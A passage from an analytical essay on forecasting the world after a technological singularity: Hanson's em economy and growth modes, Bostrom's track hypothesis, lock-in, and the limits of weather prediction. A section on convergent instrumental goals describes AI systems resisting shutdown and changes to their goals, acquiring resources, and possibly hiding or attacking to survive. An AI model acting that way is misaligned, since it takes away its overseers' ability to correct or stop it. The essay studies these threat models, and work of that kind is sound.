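where *h* is the cost of running the em, *T* is the cost of training one em for the job, *n* is the number of trained copies, and *m* is whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job. If training costs 100 and employers make a million copies, it adds only 0.0001 to each wage. The margin *m* matters more, since the owner of the only competent em could charge far more than *h*. Hanson estimates that once 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks, almost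 all wages will fall to within roughly a factor of four of the running cost.

Such a wage would be enough for an em but much too little for a human, so Hanson expects humans to live on their investments. He also expects total wages to be a larger share of world income than they are now, because there would be so many workers.

Two early reviewers doubted that wages would fall so far, and Hanson answered them in *Age of Em Criticism*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. The economist Peter St Onge couldn't see the value of an extra worker dropping to the tiny cost of running an em, however many workers there were. Neerav Kingsland, who works on education reform, suggested that copying oneself might become taboo. Hanson replied that the productivity of an extra worker was very low through most of history despite taboos against having children.

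That reply answers Kingsland's objection better than St Onge's. If 1,000 willing people are enough to fill the labour market, a taboo on copying has to hold almost everywhere, and Hanson thinks that enforcing a worldwide limit would take strong surveillance. St Onge questions how far wages would fall. In a common textbook formula, with buildings and machinery held fixed, the value of an extra worker is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of workers. A tenfold fall then takes a thousand times as many workers, and a thousandfold fall takes a billion times as many, or about 30 doublings, so wages might stay well above running costs for some time. The argument gives stronger support for the claim that wages would eventually fall to about running costs than for any estimate of when they would.

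### The rest of the forecast

Most ems in Hanson's scenario are copies of fewer than a thousand people. The copies of one person form a "clan" that acts as a unit in finance, law and politics. Ems typically think about a thousand times faster than humans, and they live in a few very dense, hot cities where cooling pipes take up about half the volume. Many exist for only a few subjective hours, because it is cheaper to copy a rested worker in the morning and end or retire the copy that evening than to let a tired one sleep. Hanson expects ems to work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day and to be more religious and more often married than people are now. After a few subjective centuries their minds become too inflexible to compete, and they retire. The era might last only a year or two in human time.

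Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, quoted the statement of confidence from Hanson's book in his review, Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if its key assumptions hold, and at least 10% allowing for the chance that they don't. If the analysis were useless whenever the assumptions failed, those figures would imply about a one in three chance that the assumptions hold. The figures are modest for such a detailed book, and they are very hard to score because nobody has said what counts as a situation or as usefully informing one.

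### Foraging, farming, industry

Hanson expects the em economy to double every month or so. He bases this partly on how fast factories can reproduce themselves. A 3D printer of the time could print about half its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. His other argument comes from economic history and doesn't depend on ems.

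In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted 54 estimates of world output, the earliest for two million years ago, with a series of exponential growth modes. In each mode output doubles at a steady interval, and then a faster mode takes over. He combined the modes in two ways. One simply adds them together. The other joins an old mode *x* to a new mode *y* by the formula

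(*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*),

which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, form. With *a* = 1 this is a plain sum, a large *a* gives a sudden switch, and an *a* near zero gives a very gradual one. The two versions fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES form.

Hanson used rounder figures in a 2008 article for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*. The three sets compare as follows:

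| | Rounded figures | Plain sum | CES form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging doubles every | 250,000 years | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming doubles every | 900 years | 860 years | 909 years |
| Industry doubles every | 15 years | 15 years, after a 58-year mode | 6.3 years |
| Next mode would double every | 3 weeks to 3 months | 0.05 to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

By the rounded figures, farming grew about 250 times faster than foraging (strictly, nearer 280), and industry 60 times faster than farming. If the next mode speeds up by a factor in the same range, its doubling time will be between about three weeks (15/250 of a year) and three months (15/60 of a year). Hanson's article instead gives "a week to a month", which fits a starting point of six years rather than 15. Hanson had argued in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that the industrial revolution is unfinished and that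 industry is slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years. Dividing six years by 250 and by 60 gives about 9 days and 37 days.

The data since then don't support the six-year figure. According to the CES fit, the fast industrial mode should have overtaken the older part of the economy in about 2020, and growth should have been speeding up before then. But the economist David Roodman notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is slower than once every 15 years.

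Three modes provide only two speed-ups to learn from. Even on the generous assumption that every speed-up is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution, the third is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three, so it has only a one in three chance of falling between the first two. The range from three weeks to three months should therefore get a probability of about one third, even if a new mode arrives and the pattern holds. Hanson sometimes adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, but brain size isn't economic output.

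The earliest of the three modes is also based on very little data. Its doubling time comes from assuming that about 10,000 early humans grew to about four million over two million years, which is between eight and nine doublings. If the population had started at 100,000, the doubling time would be about 375,000 years, and the shift to farming would have sped up growth more than 400-fold. In his blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on these early eras "pretty poor".

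Hanson tested the models using only data up to 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The CES form, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold. But industry was well under way in 1900, so this doesn't test whether the method can foresee a new mode. A harder test is to forecast from 1700, using the rounded figures for foraging and farming. Someone who assumed that growth would speed up 250-fold again, from farming's doubling time of 900 years, would have predicted a new mode that doubled every 3.6 years. That is about four times too fast, but much closer to the actual 15 years than a forecast that farming growth would continue.

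Roodman fits much the same history without dividing it into growth modes. In his model, the growth rate rises continuously with the size of the economy, subject to random shocks, and each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. Extended forward, the model projects infinite output, with a median date of 2047. Roodman accepts that this contradicts the laws of physics, but he takes it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest and could collapse as well as accelerate. If he is right, there is no next mode, and so no doubling time to calculate for it.

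The blog essay *Hyperbolic growth* also reads the record as continuous acceleration. It lists successive doublings of world output since the year 0 that took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The next doubling took 20 years, so on either reading growth has not accelerated since about 1975. The long record is a good reason to give much faster growth a serious probability, but it is too weak to support a specific doubling time in weeks. In the abstract of the December 2000 version of his paper, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

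### What the critics said

Alexander admired *The Age of Em* but thought that Hanson overstated the success of past forecasters. Most of Hanson's examples looked 10 to 30 years ahead and predicted simple quantities. The exception was John Watkins, an engineer who in 1900 described life a century later, and Alexander counts only eight of his 28 predictions as even somewhat correct. Watkins expected English to drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. Alexander thought Hanson made the same dangerous assumption when he supposed, as he often did, that competition will push future people towards the best institutions.

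He also thought competition would change ems far more than Hanson allows. Employers would edit and drug them until they thought only about work and no longer fell in love. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, another post on Overcoming Bias, that Alexander accepted nearly all the book's claims within its main focus and disagreed only about how likely the scenario was and how good it would be. This understates their disagreement, because they also differed on what would happen in the scenario, including whether ems would fall in love.

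Hanson's more substantial answer was that human habits are useful. Breaks raise productivity even in well-motivated workers, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and friendships help people get things done. He expected competition to keep these traits, at least early in the em era. A reader replied under the post that an em edited to do the same work with 10% less computing could take over a whole industry, so research into such edits would be extremely lucrative. The reader's argument is stronger, because the wage argument already depends on the most profitable em spreading everywhere, and the same process would remake the ems themselves unless brains are very hard to improve.

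Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, where Hanson also teaches, made ten criticisms in a post on Econlib (2016). Several of them form a dilemma about what ems are like. Caplan argued that if employers choose whom to copy, they will choose the most robot-like people they can find, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson's forecasts about love and religion, which he bases on ordinary people, would then be mostly wrong. But if ems are like ordinary people, they may take humans' property.

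Hanson hopes that humans will retire peacefully, because ems would depend on the same legal and financial system as humans, and robbing one group of retirees would threaten it. Caplan replied that the risk accumulates over em generations. If each generation has a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans, and about 100 generations pass in a human year, the chance is roughly 40% over one year and 63% over the two years that the era might last. This calculation assumes that the risk is independent in each generation. If the legal order is sound or unsound from the start, the risk doesn't accumulate this way. Even so, Caplan is right that humanity's peaceful retirement is among the least secure forecasts in the book, and it is probably the one that human readers care about most.

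Caplan called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He named zoning, natural resources and political resistance as three of hundreds of possible bottlenecks, and pointed out that slow humans would have to do any crucial task that ems did badly. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. In a second Econlib (2016) post he wrote that the economy will never double in a year, whatever happens with AI. Yudkowsky asked in a comment there which bottleneck no amount of technological progress could double in a year. Under the first post, Hanson replied to other readers but not to Caplan. He told one reader that an em economy would mostly produce what ems need to subsist, such as computers, energy and cooling.

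Both economists accept that economics applies to a world of ems. But doubling the present growth rate would shorten a 15-year doubling time to seven and a half years, or 90 months, while Hanson uses one month. Two economists from the same university, reasoning from the same premise, differ by a factor of at least 90. Standard theory evidently does little to constrain the growth rate, though it may constrain wages much more tightly.

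The physicist Richard Jones doubted that anyone understands human societies well enough to predict what posthuman ones would be like, and thought that Hanson weakened his argument by often failing to reach firm predictions. Hanson answered in *Age of Em Criticism* that he would rather rely on the experts in each field than on general scepticism, and that economists already apply their theories to distant and past societies with different technology. Economists do this, but they usually know how those societies turned out, which makes it much easier to choose the theory that fits.

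### If trained models come first

Nobody has emulated a human brain, but companies already sell AI models for programming, writing and other mental work. These models learn from large amounts of data instead of copying a particular brain. Hanson's assumption that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived now looks unlikely to hold. If the chance that ems come first is, say, one in twenty, his 30% for the case where the assumptions hold adds only 1.5 percentage points to the unconditional figure. Any other value the book has as a forecast must come from the parts that don't depend on ems.

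On this view, the wage argument still applies after a singularity, because it requires only that people can copy a worker cheaply. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies it to AGI, meaning AI that can do the full range of human work. In the short run, AGIs may multiply faster than physical capital, which would push wages down, though technical progress could make labour productive enough to keep wages steady or raise them. In the long run, land and energy become the limiting resources, and Epoch AI finds it highly plausible that human wages will fall below subsistence.

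However, the wage formula needs reinterpreting for trained models. An em rents its hardware out of its pay, but a company owns a trained model, so *w* becomes the price the company charges. Training can be very expensive, but the cost per copy is small if there are enough copies. The margin *m* could be large as long as only one or two companies own a model good enough for the job. In either case, humans can't charge more than the machine's price for identical work. Hanson noted in IEEE Spectrum that some rich people might still pay for service by a real human, and wages for that work could rise.

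He also wrote there that rapid growth needs only machines that can do most important mental tasks as well as people, however they came to do so. His reason was that factories could then produce workers as quickly as they produce other equipment. His growth forecast is therefore relevant to trained models, though it is still as uncertain as the dispute with Caplan showed.

The forecasts that depend on ems having human brains are much less reliable. Trained models have no childhood, marriage or need for sleep, and evidence about how people work gives no reason to expect that models will take breaks or become inflexible after a few subjective centuries. Developers also routinely retrain and modify models, so the assumption that kept ems similar to the people they came from no longer applies. Caplan thought this difference would be modest, because employers would have chosen robot-like people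 to emulate anyway. If he was right, the chapters on ems' love lives would have been wrong even if brain emulation had come first.

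## The view that goals and competition narrow the outcomes

Hanson's em scenario depends on what the workers are like, so much of it fails if they turn out differently. Other writers try to forecast where the world will end up without describing how it gets there. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives the example of a traveller whose location may be impossible to predict an hour after she sets out, but who will predictably be at her destination after five hours. She is an exception to Hanson's 1998 rule that prediction gets harder as the gap between a forecast and its target date widens. The rule can fail for things that are heading somewhere and will stay there.

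An attractor is a state that a system reaches from many different starting points and then stays in. A marble dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom, and we can predict this without tracing its path. The world after the transition might have attractors because powerful minds may aim at particular states, or because competition may eliminate everyone who doesn't behave in a particular way.

### Bostrom's tracks

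In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom reasoned that people can influence what the first superintelligences value, because people will either create them or become them. With advanced technology, the superintelligences could make the world conform to their values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people will plausibly hold at the time and work out which state of the world would maximize each. Bostrom treated these states as attractors and predicted that the world would probably settle into one of them. He called this the track hypothesis, because once events are on course for one of these states, they continue until they reach it.

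The hypothesis assumes that the creators' values pass to the machine without error, that the machine keeps them, that it has enough power to realise them, and that no rival interferes.

Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence might end up with unintended values, but only through a serious mistake. He thought a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the universe into park benches, but found it hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build one. The mistake looks easier to make now, because developers train models on data and then test the result instead of writing down a goal. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), released by the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman write that people know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling other people, though they expect that enough time and effort would solve the problem. Such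 a mistake would still narrow the outcomes, since a machine with the goal of making park benches steers towards a definite result. But forecasters could no longer work out the likely results from what influential people want.

The usual argument for the second premise is that a machine that wants park benches can foresee that there will be fewer of them if it comes to want something else, so by its present standards it would be wrong to change its goal. This argument covers only deliberate changes. People seem to store their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, and Finnveden and colleagues point out that if AGI does the same, new experience could shift its values without it deciding to change them. A goal also depends on concepts whose meaning can change. A machine with the goal of preserving democracy would have to decide who gets a vote once minds can be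 copied, and two honest answers could produce very different societies.

Bostrom's later work supports the third premise. His Technological Completion Conjecture holds that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, our civilisation will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture would be false if some capability were too difficult for any amount of effort to reach. If it is roughly true, it is easier to foresee which capabilities the later world will have than when it will get them. Bostrom thought it much harder to predict how these capabilities would be used, because that depends on institutions, individual choices and chance. The track hypothesis predicts their use from a single ruling value, so it depends heavily on the premise about rivals.

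Two powerful agents with different values might fight or strike a bargain, and a bargain may produce a world that nobody has listed. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several independent agents, but he gave no argument for this in his comment.

As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives each of the four premises an 80% chance and treats them as independent. The chance that all four hold is then about 41%. If eight values are equally plausible, each of the eight outcomes gets about 5%, and the remaining 59% goes to worlds that the hypothesis doesn't describe. These estimates are still informative, because few people would otherwise give even a 5% chance to a universe deliberately arranged to contain as much pleasure as possible.

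### Means that many goals share

A forecaster who doesn't know a machine's final goal may still be able to predict some of its behavior. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that machines with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He called such aims convergent instrumental goals because they are means to a wide range of final goals. His list also includes better thinking and better technology. Bostrom needed such an argument because he believed that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so we can infer very little about a machine's final goal from its intelligence.

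A simple case shows why machines with different goals would often choose the same means. Suppose a machine can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which leaves nine others within reach. If its final goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, the best one will be among the nine 90% of the time. So we can predict with 90% confidence that the machine will keep running, without knowing its goal.

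The 90% figure assumes that goals are random, but developers don't choose a machine's goals at random. If they successfully train a machine to shut down on request, they have given it one of the unusual goals. Modest goals also weaken the argument, since a machine whose goal is to answer one question and then stop has little use for a galaxy's resources. The convergence argument is therefore more reliable for machines with open-ended goals than for machines in general.

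Bostrom also cautioned that although we can expect a superintelligence to pursue resources and its own survival, it may do so in ways nobody has thought of. A machine trying to survive might bargain, hide or attack, with very different consequences for everyone else.

The night sky offers a rough test of whether such minds expand. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, cites an estimate of about 10¹⁰ habitable planets in our galaxy, and sets out four statements:

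- Primitive life has a significant chance of evolving into a technological civilisation.
- A civilisation that prospers for a few hundred more years can probably build machines that copy themselves.
- It could then spread at perhaps a tenth of the speed of light, and has a significant chance of choosing to.
- We would notice if such a wave crossed our path.

If life also starts easily, the four claims can't all be true, because nobody has noticed any sign of other civilisations. But we can't tell from this silence which one is false. If technological civilisations are very rare, the silence is no evidence about what they do, so it counts only weakly against the forecast of expansion.

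### What spreads when nobody is in charge

Selection gives a second way to predict behaviour without knowing what anybody wants. If some agents spread faster than others, they will eventually occupy most of the places open to competition. Hanson (2008) wrote that what our descendants do in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Biologists can predict a good deal from physical limits and selection because genes, creatures and tribes compete with little coordination on larger scales.

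He had worked out the consequences for interstellar colonisation ten years earlier. In the model that Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, describes, colonists land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources for *s* years, and then launch *N* "seeds" at speed *v* towards oases a distance *x* away. One generation therefore lasts *T* = *s* + *x*/*v* years. If colonists have to launch *A* seeds for one to survive the trip, each colony founds *N*/*A* new ones while unoccupied oases are plentiful. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies act independently, and that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases. After long enough, the colonists at the leading edge will be those whose strategy solves this problem:

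maximise *x*/*T*, subject to *N*/*A* ≥ 1.

A colony with more than one surviving seed could have launched a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and still left a descendant further ahead. Selection therefore favors earlier launches until, on average, only one seed from each colony survives.

In an example with invented figures, each flight covers 10 light-years at half the speed of light, taking 20 years, and one seed in 100 survives. Patient colonists wait 80 years and launch 1,000 seeds, so each colony founds ten more, and they advance 10 light-years per century. Hasty colonists wait 30 years and can launch only 100 seeds, so each colony founds one more, but they advance 10 light-years every 50 years. The patient colonies multiply far faster, but after 10,000 years they are only 1,000 light-years out, while the hasty ones have reached 2,000.

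The model yields specific forecasts. Colonists at the edge should invest heavily in tough seeds. If seeds face a constant risk per light-year and one plain seed in a trillion survives, doubling a seed's penetrating power halves that risk and raises its odds of survival to their square root, one in a million. Doubling it again raises the odds to one in a thousand. Hanson also derived two cases in which colonists should not launch until local growth slows, which suggests that colonists with the selected preferences would stay in our solar system until economic growth stops accelerating. Because stragglers hurry to catch up with the frontier, the model also allows for large quiet regions full of unused resources, which is roughly what astronomers see.

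All this mostly describes how colonists behave at the frontier, but most of the colonised volume eventually lies far behind it. It also leaves open what the colonists value. Shulman raised this problem on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) by imagining two neighbouring civilisations, the Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with happy lives, and the Locusts, who want only to expand as fast as possible. He asked how large an advantage the Locusts would have. It may be small, because the Eudaimonians could expand in the same way while the frontier was open, and create the happy lives behind it.

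Even a small handicap could matter, though. Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light-years apart and the Eudaimonians expand 1% more slowly. Directly away from the Locusts, they would arrive first for 990 light-years, and beyond that the Locusts would get everything. With a handicap of one part in a million, the limit would be about 10 million light-years. Nobody knows how much speed the Eudaimonians would lose by caring about something other than expansion, so we can't forecast which values would dominate.

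The better convergence predicts agents' behaviour, the less selection helps predict what the winners will do with their gains. If all capable agents use the same means whatever their final goals, competition does not favour any final goal over another. Finnveden and colleagues make this point about AI systems, arguing that values would mostly stop outcompeting one another if the systems pursued instrumental goals equally well whatever they ultimately wanted.

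### One power or many

A singleton is a single decision-making agency at the highest level, with no effective rival. It could be a world government, an alliance or one machine. The outcome under a singleton depends mostly on what it wants. We can predict that it will probably guard its position, but it has no competitors for selection to favor, so if it loses interest in space, it can leave space unsettled indefinitely.

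When there are many powers, one power's refusal to expand changes very little, because others will expand anyway. Competition therefore makes expansion more predictable, but not what the expansion will finally be used for. Bostrom expected economic rationality to predict some of the behaviour of competing agents, and the argument that copying drives wages down also depends on competition between employers.

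Even so, a world of many powers could be violent or static. Torres, writing in Nautilus, drew on evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that colonising space could make human annihilation more likely. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, called this Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how the world could become static. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets them first can keep them indefinitely, so the original division of space will strongly influence how it is divided later. Even if we knew there would be many powers, we couldn't predict war or stability without knowing whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage at the end of technological development.

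Forecasters don't know whether a singleton will arise, and this uncertainty weakens some forecasts more than others. Suppose a singleton and a world of many powers are equally likely, and a forecaster gives rapid expansion a 60% chance under a singleton and a 95% chance with many powers. The overall chance of rapid expansion is still 77.5%. But if a particular value has a 30% chance of ruling everything under a singleton and practically none otherwise, its overall chance is only 15%. The type of world could also change later. Several powers might merge, or a singleton might send out independent colonies that are too far away to govern.

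### Lock-in

Lock-in happens when a state of affairs, such as a set of values or institutions, becomes very hard to change. In Finnveden and colleagues' definition, the long-run outcome of some important feature of the future is notably uncertain before the lock-in event, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction counts as lock-in under this definition.

They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Such an institution would have to survive in three respects:

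1. It must not lose its record of the values. Digital error correction and copies in many places make this easy.
2. It must keep following them. The institution can restart an unaltered copy of its original AI to judge hard cases, and have several copies vote.
3. It must not be overthrown. If loyal AI systems do all the essential work, the institution doesn't depend on soldiers who might mutiny, and it can afford to watch everyone else.

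MacAskill compares restarting the original AI to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

The second requirement is the least secure, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept. Voting works well against random errors. If each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of drifting, a majority drifts only about once in 100,000 cases. But if one argument persuades every copy that hears it, all five drift together. As a last resort, the institution could keep its systems away from troubling ideas, or halt philosophical and technological progress altogether. A singleton could probably survive doing that, but an institution whose rivals kept improving their technology might not, unless it and its rivals had all signed a treaty enforced by AI systems.

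Even if lock-in is feasible, people may not attempt it. MacAskill argues that they will want to, because continued power helps to protect whatever they value. This applies the convergence argument to politics. He also thinks they could begin with weak tools. A government that can secure its power for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 years to secure the next 40. He calls this process "lock-in escape velocity".

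Whether a government can last indefinitely depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. If every stage carries a 10% risk, the government has only a 35% chance of completing ten stages, or about 10,000 years. If the risk instead halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of never losing power is about 81%. Very little historical evidence suggests that rulers can keep cutting the risk like this. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. They argue that foreign intervention and internal rebellion, two other causes of past instability, need not threaten a dominant institution with loyal AI staff.

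A more general argument doesn't depend on any plot to seize power. If society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% within 1,000 years and over 99% within 5,000. The yearly chance might not stay fixed, but if it fell permanently to almost nothing, something would have stabilised society in a different way.

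Hanson objected to an earlier version of MacAskill's case in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He thought MacAskill had mixed up two processes, a takeover by one power with stable values and a competition that leaves the fittest values most common. He argued that immortality guarantees neither a takeover nor stable values. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely while their values change, and software degrades even if nobody deletes it. Hanson concluded that a takeover needs one AI to race far ahead of everybody else, which he doubts will happen. He also warned that a central power strong enough to prevent bad lock-in could itself cause it.

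Hanson's examples show that long life doesn't produce stability by itself. They are weaker against an institution that deliberately restarts old copies to check new ones, since no firm or nation has been able to do that. He also argues that any ruler of Earth would meet rival aliens in roughly a billion years. That matters if the claim is that stability would last forever, but a forecast that held for even a million years would be remarkable. His doubt about takeover is more damaging, because the argument for stability is strongest when one institution already dominates.

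Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) also lists as contentious three claims in MacAskill's broader account of history: that society is still relatively malleable, that people can shape its future values, and that it becomes rigid after an early malleable period. The later world may be easier to foresee than he thinks if values are already fairly rigid, but it will be harder to foresee if they never become rigid.

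MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or a takeover by AI. A one-in-three chance of complete lock-in, with no change otherwise, would produce the same expected drop. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, though the ball always settles into one slot.

Knowing that some outcome will be locked in does not help us predict which one. Finnveden and colleagues measure stability by the predictions of an observer far better informed than we are, so a future can be stable by their standard while we have no idea what it contains. Suppose a forecaster today is certain that one of five constitutions will be locked in but has no evidence about which. The forecaster loses 2.32 bits on the logarithmic score, the same as with no theory of lock-in. Someone living just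 after the lock-in could forecast the constitution for a million years and lose almost nothing. People living before it can do better than equal odds only if they have evidence about who will have power at the time and what those people or machines will want, or if they can choose the outcome themselves.

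## The view that this is ordinary unpredictability, tested on weather and markets

Hanson and Bostrom tried to show that people can foresee something of the world after a technological singularity. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who had designed an early scheme for digital money, made a different objection in a blog post of 17 January 2011. He wrote that futurists are notoriously bad at predicting the future, and asked what was supposed to be new about an unpredictable one. If a singularity is a point past which we cannot predict, he argued, then the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so are most aspects of the weather and many quantum events.

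Meteorologists and economists have spent decades working out how and why their forecasts fail, so we can test this comparison in more detail than we can test most claims about the transition.

### Szabo's comparison and Branwen's reply

The first commenter to object, writing anonymously, accepted that nobody can predict next week's weather or share prices. But the commenter argued that we still have a general idea of what the world will be like, and that we would lose even that after a singularity, much as people without language could not have imagined life with it. Szabo doubted that people ever have such a general idea. He described some past changes as "unpredictably unpredictable, not predictably unpredictable", and asked how many people in the early 1950s imagined life after the sexual revolution, or in the 1440s imagined a society where most people could read.

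Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher and writer, disputed the comparison with weather and markets. Share prices rise by some percentage a year in the long run, and their swings have fat tails, meaning that extreme moves happen much more often than a bell curve implies. The weather has even more stable features. People argue about whether the planet will warm by zero or five degrees, but they agree that it won't warm by a million. Models of both therefore do better than a maximum-entropy guess, which spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow. After a singularity, Branwen argued, we don't know whether there will be humans, or anything at all. Growth might shoot upwards, one agency might rule, or people might carry on much as before with better phones. He concluded that the maximum-entropy guess is the best we have in that case, unless people intervene to make some outcome more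 likely.

A model can easily beat a maximum-entropy guess and still give us little of the information we wanted. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over a million one-degree bands of warming loses about 19.9 bits, while one who spreads it over five bands loses 2.3. Nearly all of the 17.6-bit gain comes from excluding temperatures that nobody expected.

Szabo replied to other parts of Branwen's comment but not to this one. His answer to the anonymous commenter also fits poorly with his original comparison. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day six months from now, but records show how often it rains there at that time of year. People in 1950 had no comparable record of how often sexual revolutions occur. The weather and the sexual revolution both surprised forecasters, but for different reasons, and only weather forecasters could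 reliably estimate how far off they were likely to be.

### How small errors ruin a weather forecast

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied equations that involve no chance at all, so that the present state of the system fixes every later one. Edward Lorenz was a meteorologist at MIT, and his main example was a very simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

d*x*/d*t* = σ(*y* − *x*)

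d*y*/d*t* = *x*(*r* − *z*) − *y*

d*z*/d*t* = *xy* − *bz*

Here *x* is the speed at which the fluid turns over, *y* is the temperature difference between its rising and sinking parts, and *z* measures how far the temperature departs from a steady change with height. The number *r* measures the strength of the heating, and σ and *b* are constants. With σ = 10, *b* = 8/3 and *r* = 28, *x*, *y* and *z* stay within fixed bounds but never settle into a repeating cycle.

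Lorenz found that a system that stays within bounds and never repeats is ordinarily unstable, so two slightly different starting states can develop into very different ones. A bounded system has to come back very close to states it has visited before. If nearby states always stayed close, the system would then roughly repeat what it did the last time, so in a system that never repeats, nearby states must diverge.

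The atmosphere doesn't repeat itself. Lorenz (1982) considered this sufficient evidence that it is unstable, but added that it doesn't show how far ahead forecasts must fail. Lorenz (1975) had made the same point about the theory in general, which establishes that predictability will eventually decay but not how fast. Arguments that foresight must fail at some point after superhuman intelligence arrives have the same gap. Even a sound one might not establish whether foresight fails after a week or a thousand years.

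Better measurements extend the range of a weather forecast only slowly, as with the chaotic equation in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*. Suppose the error in today's measurements is 1/64 of the maximum error, which is the typical difference between two unrelated days in the same season. If the error doubles every two days, it reaches the maximum after six doublings, or 12 days, and the forecast is then no better than picking a random day from the same season. Instruments twice as accurate would cut the initial error to 1/128, which takes seven doublings to reach the maximum, so the forecast would be useful for only two more days.

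If halving the initial error extends a forecast by two days, there is no final limit, because a forecaster can always halve the error again. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that some fluids do have a limit. Their equations contain no chance, but no observer could distinguish them from systems that do. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones, so tracking smaller eddies adds hardly any time to the forecast.

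A scaling argument in ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), a set of slides from the European weather centre, makes this exact. Let *k* be the wavenumber, which is larger for smaller eddies, and let *E*(*k*) be the energy of motion at that scale. The time an error takes to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large is roughly

*t*(*k*) = *k*^(−3/2) *E*(*k*)^(−1/2).

If the energy falls off as *k*^(−*p*), this time is proportional to *k*^(−(3−*p*)/2). Lorenz used *p* = 5/3, so halving an eddy's size multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the last and largest step takes one day, the steps before it take 0.63 days, 0.40 days, 0.25 days and so on, and the total never exceeds about 2.7 days, however small the first eddy was. If *p* is 3 or more, the steps don't get shorter, and the sum has no upper limit.

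Whether there is a hard limit therefore depends on how the atmosphere's energy is distributed across scales, and meteorologists have disputed Lorenz's treatment of this. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection is that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow but then emphasised results for the 5/3 energy distribution. Durran and Gingrich (2014) questioned how much the smallest scales matter in practice. In simulations of two winter storms, the differences between forecasts were largest at the longest wavelengths from the start. They suggested that large-scale errors may often limit regional forecasts, even without errors spreading up from the smallest eddies.

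### Whether the limit is two weeks

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the well-known limit of about two weeks on weather forecasting, often credited to Lorenz, to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. They found that errors doubled every five days in one of the first computer models of the whole atmosphere. Later estimates are somewhat longer. One study found that cutting the error in today's starting measurements by 90% would extend forecast skill at middle latitudes to about 15 days. In experiments that compare two nearly identical runs of a detailed model, errors level off after 17 days at middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts gives some skill out to about 23 days.

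Vonich and Hakim then produced a much larger figure using GraphCast, a weather model that learned from past weather records instead of solving the equations of physics. They ran a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere, compared it with what had happened, and calculated how to change the starting state to improve the forecast. They repeated this many times for each of 732 starting times in 2020. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in such records, and they reduced the average error at ten days by 86%. The worst case improved by 77%. In 61 runs with more precise arithmetic, the adjusted forecasts kept practical skill for 27.5 days and did detectably better than the unadjusted ones until day 33.

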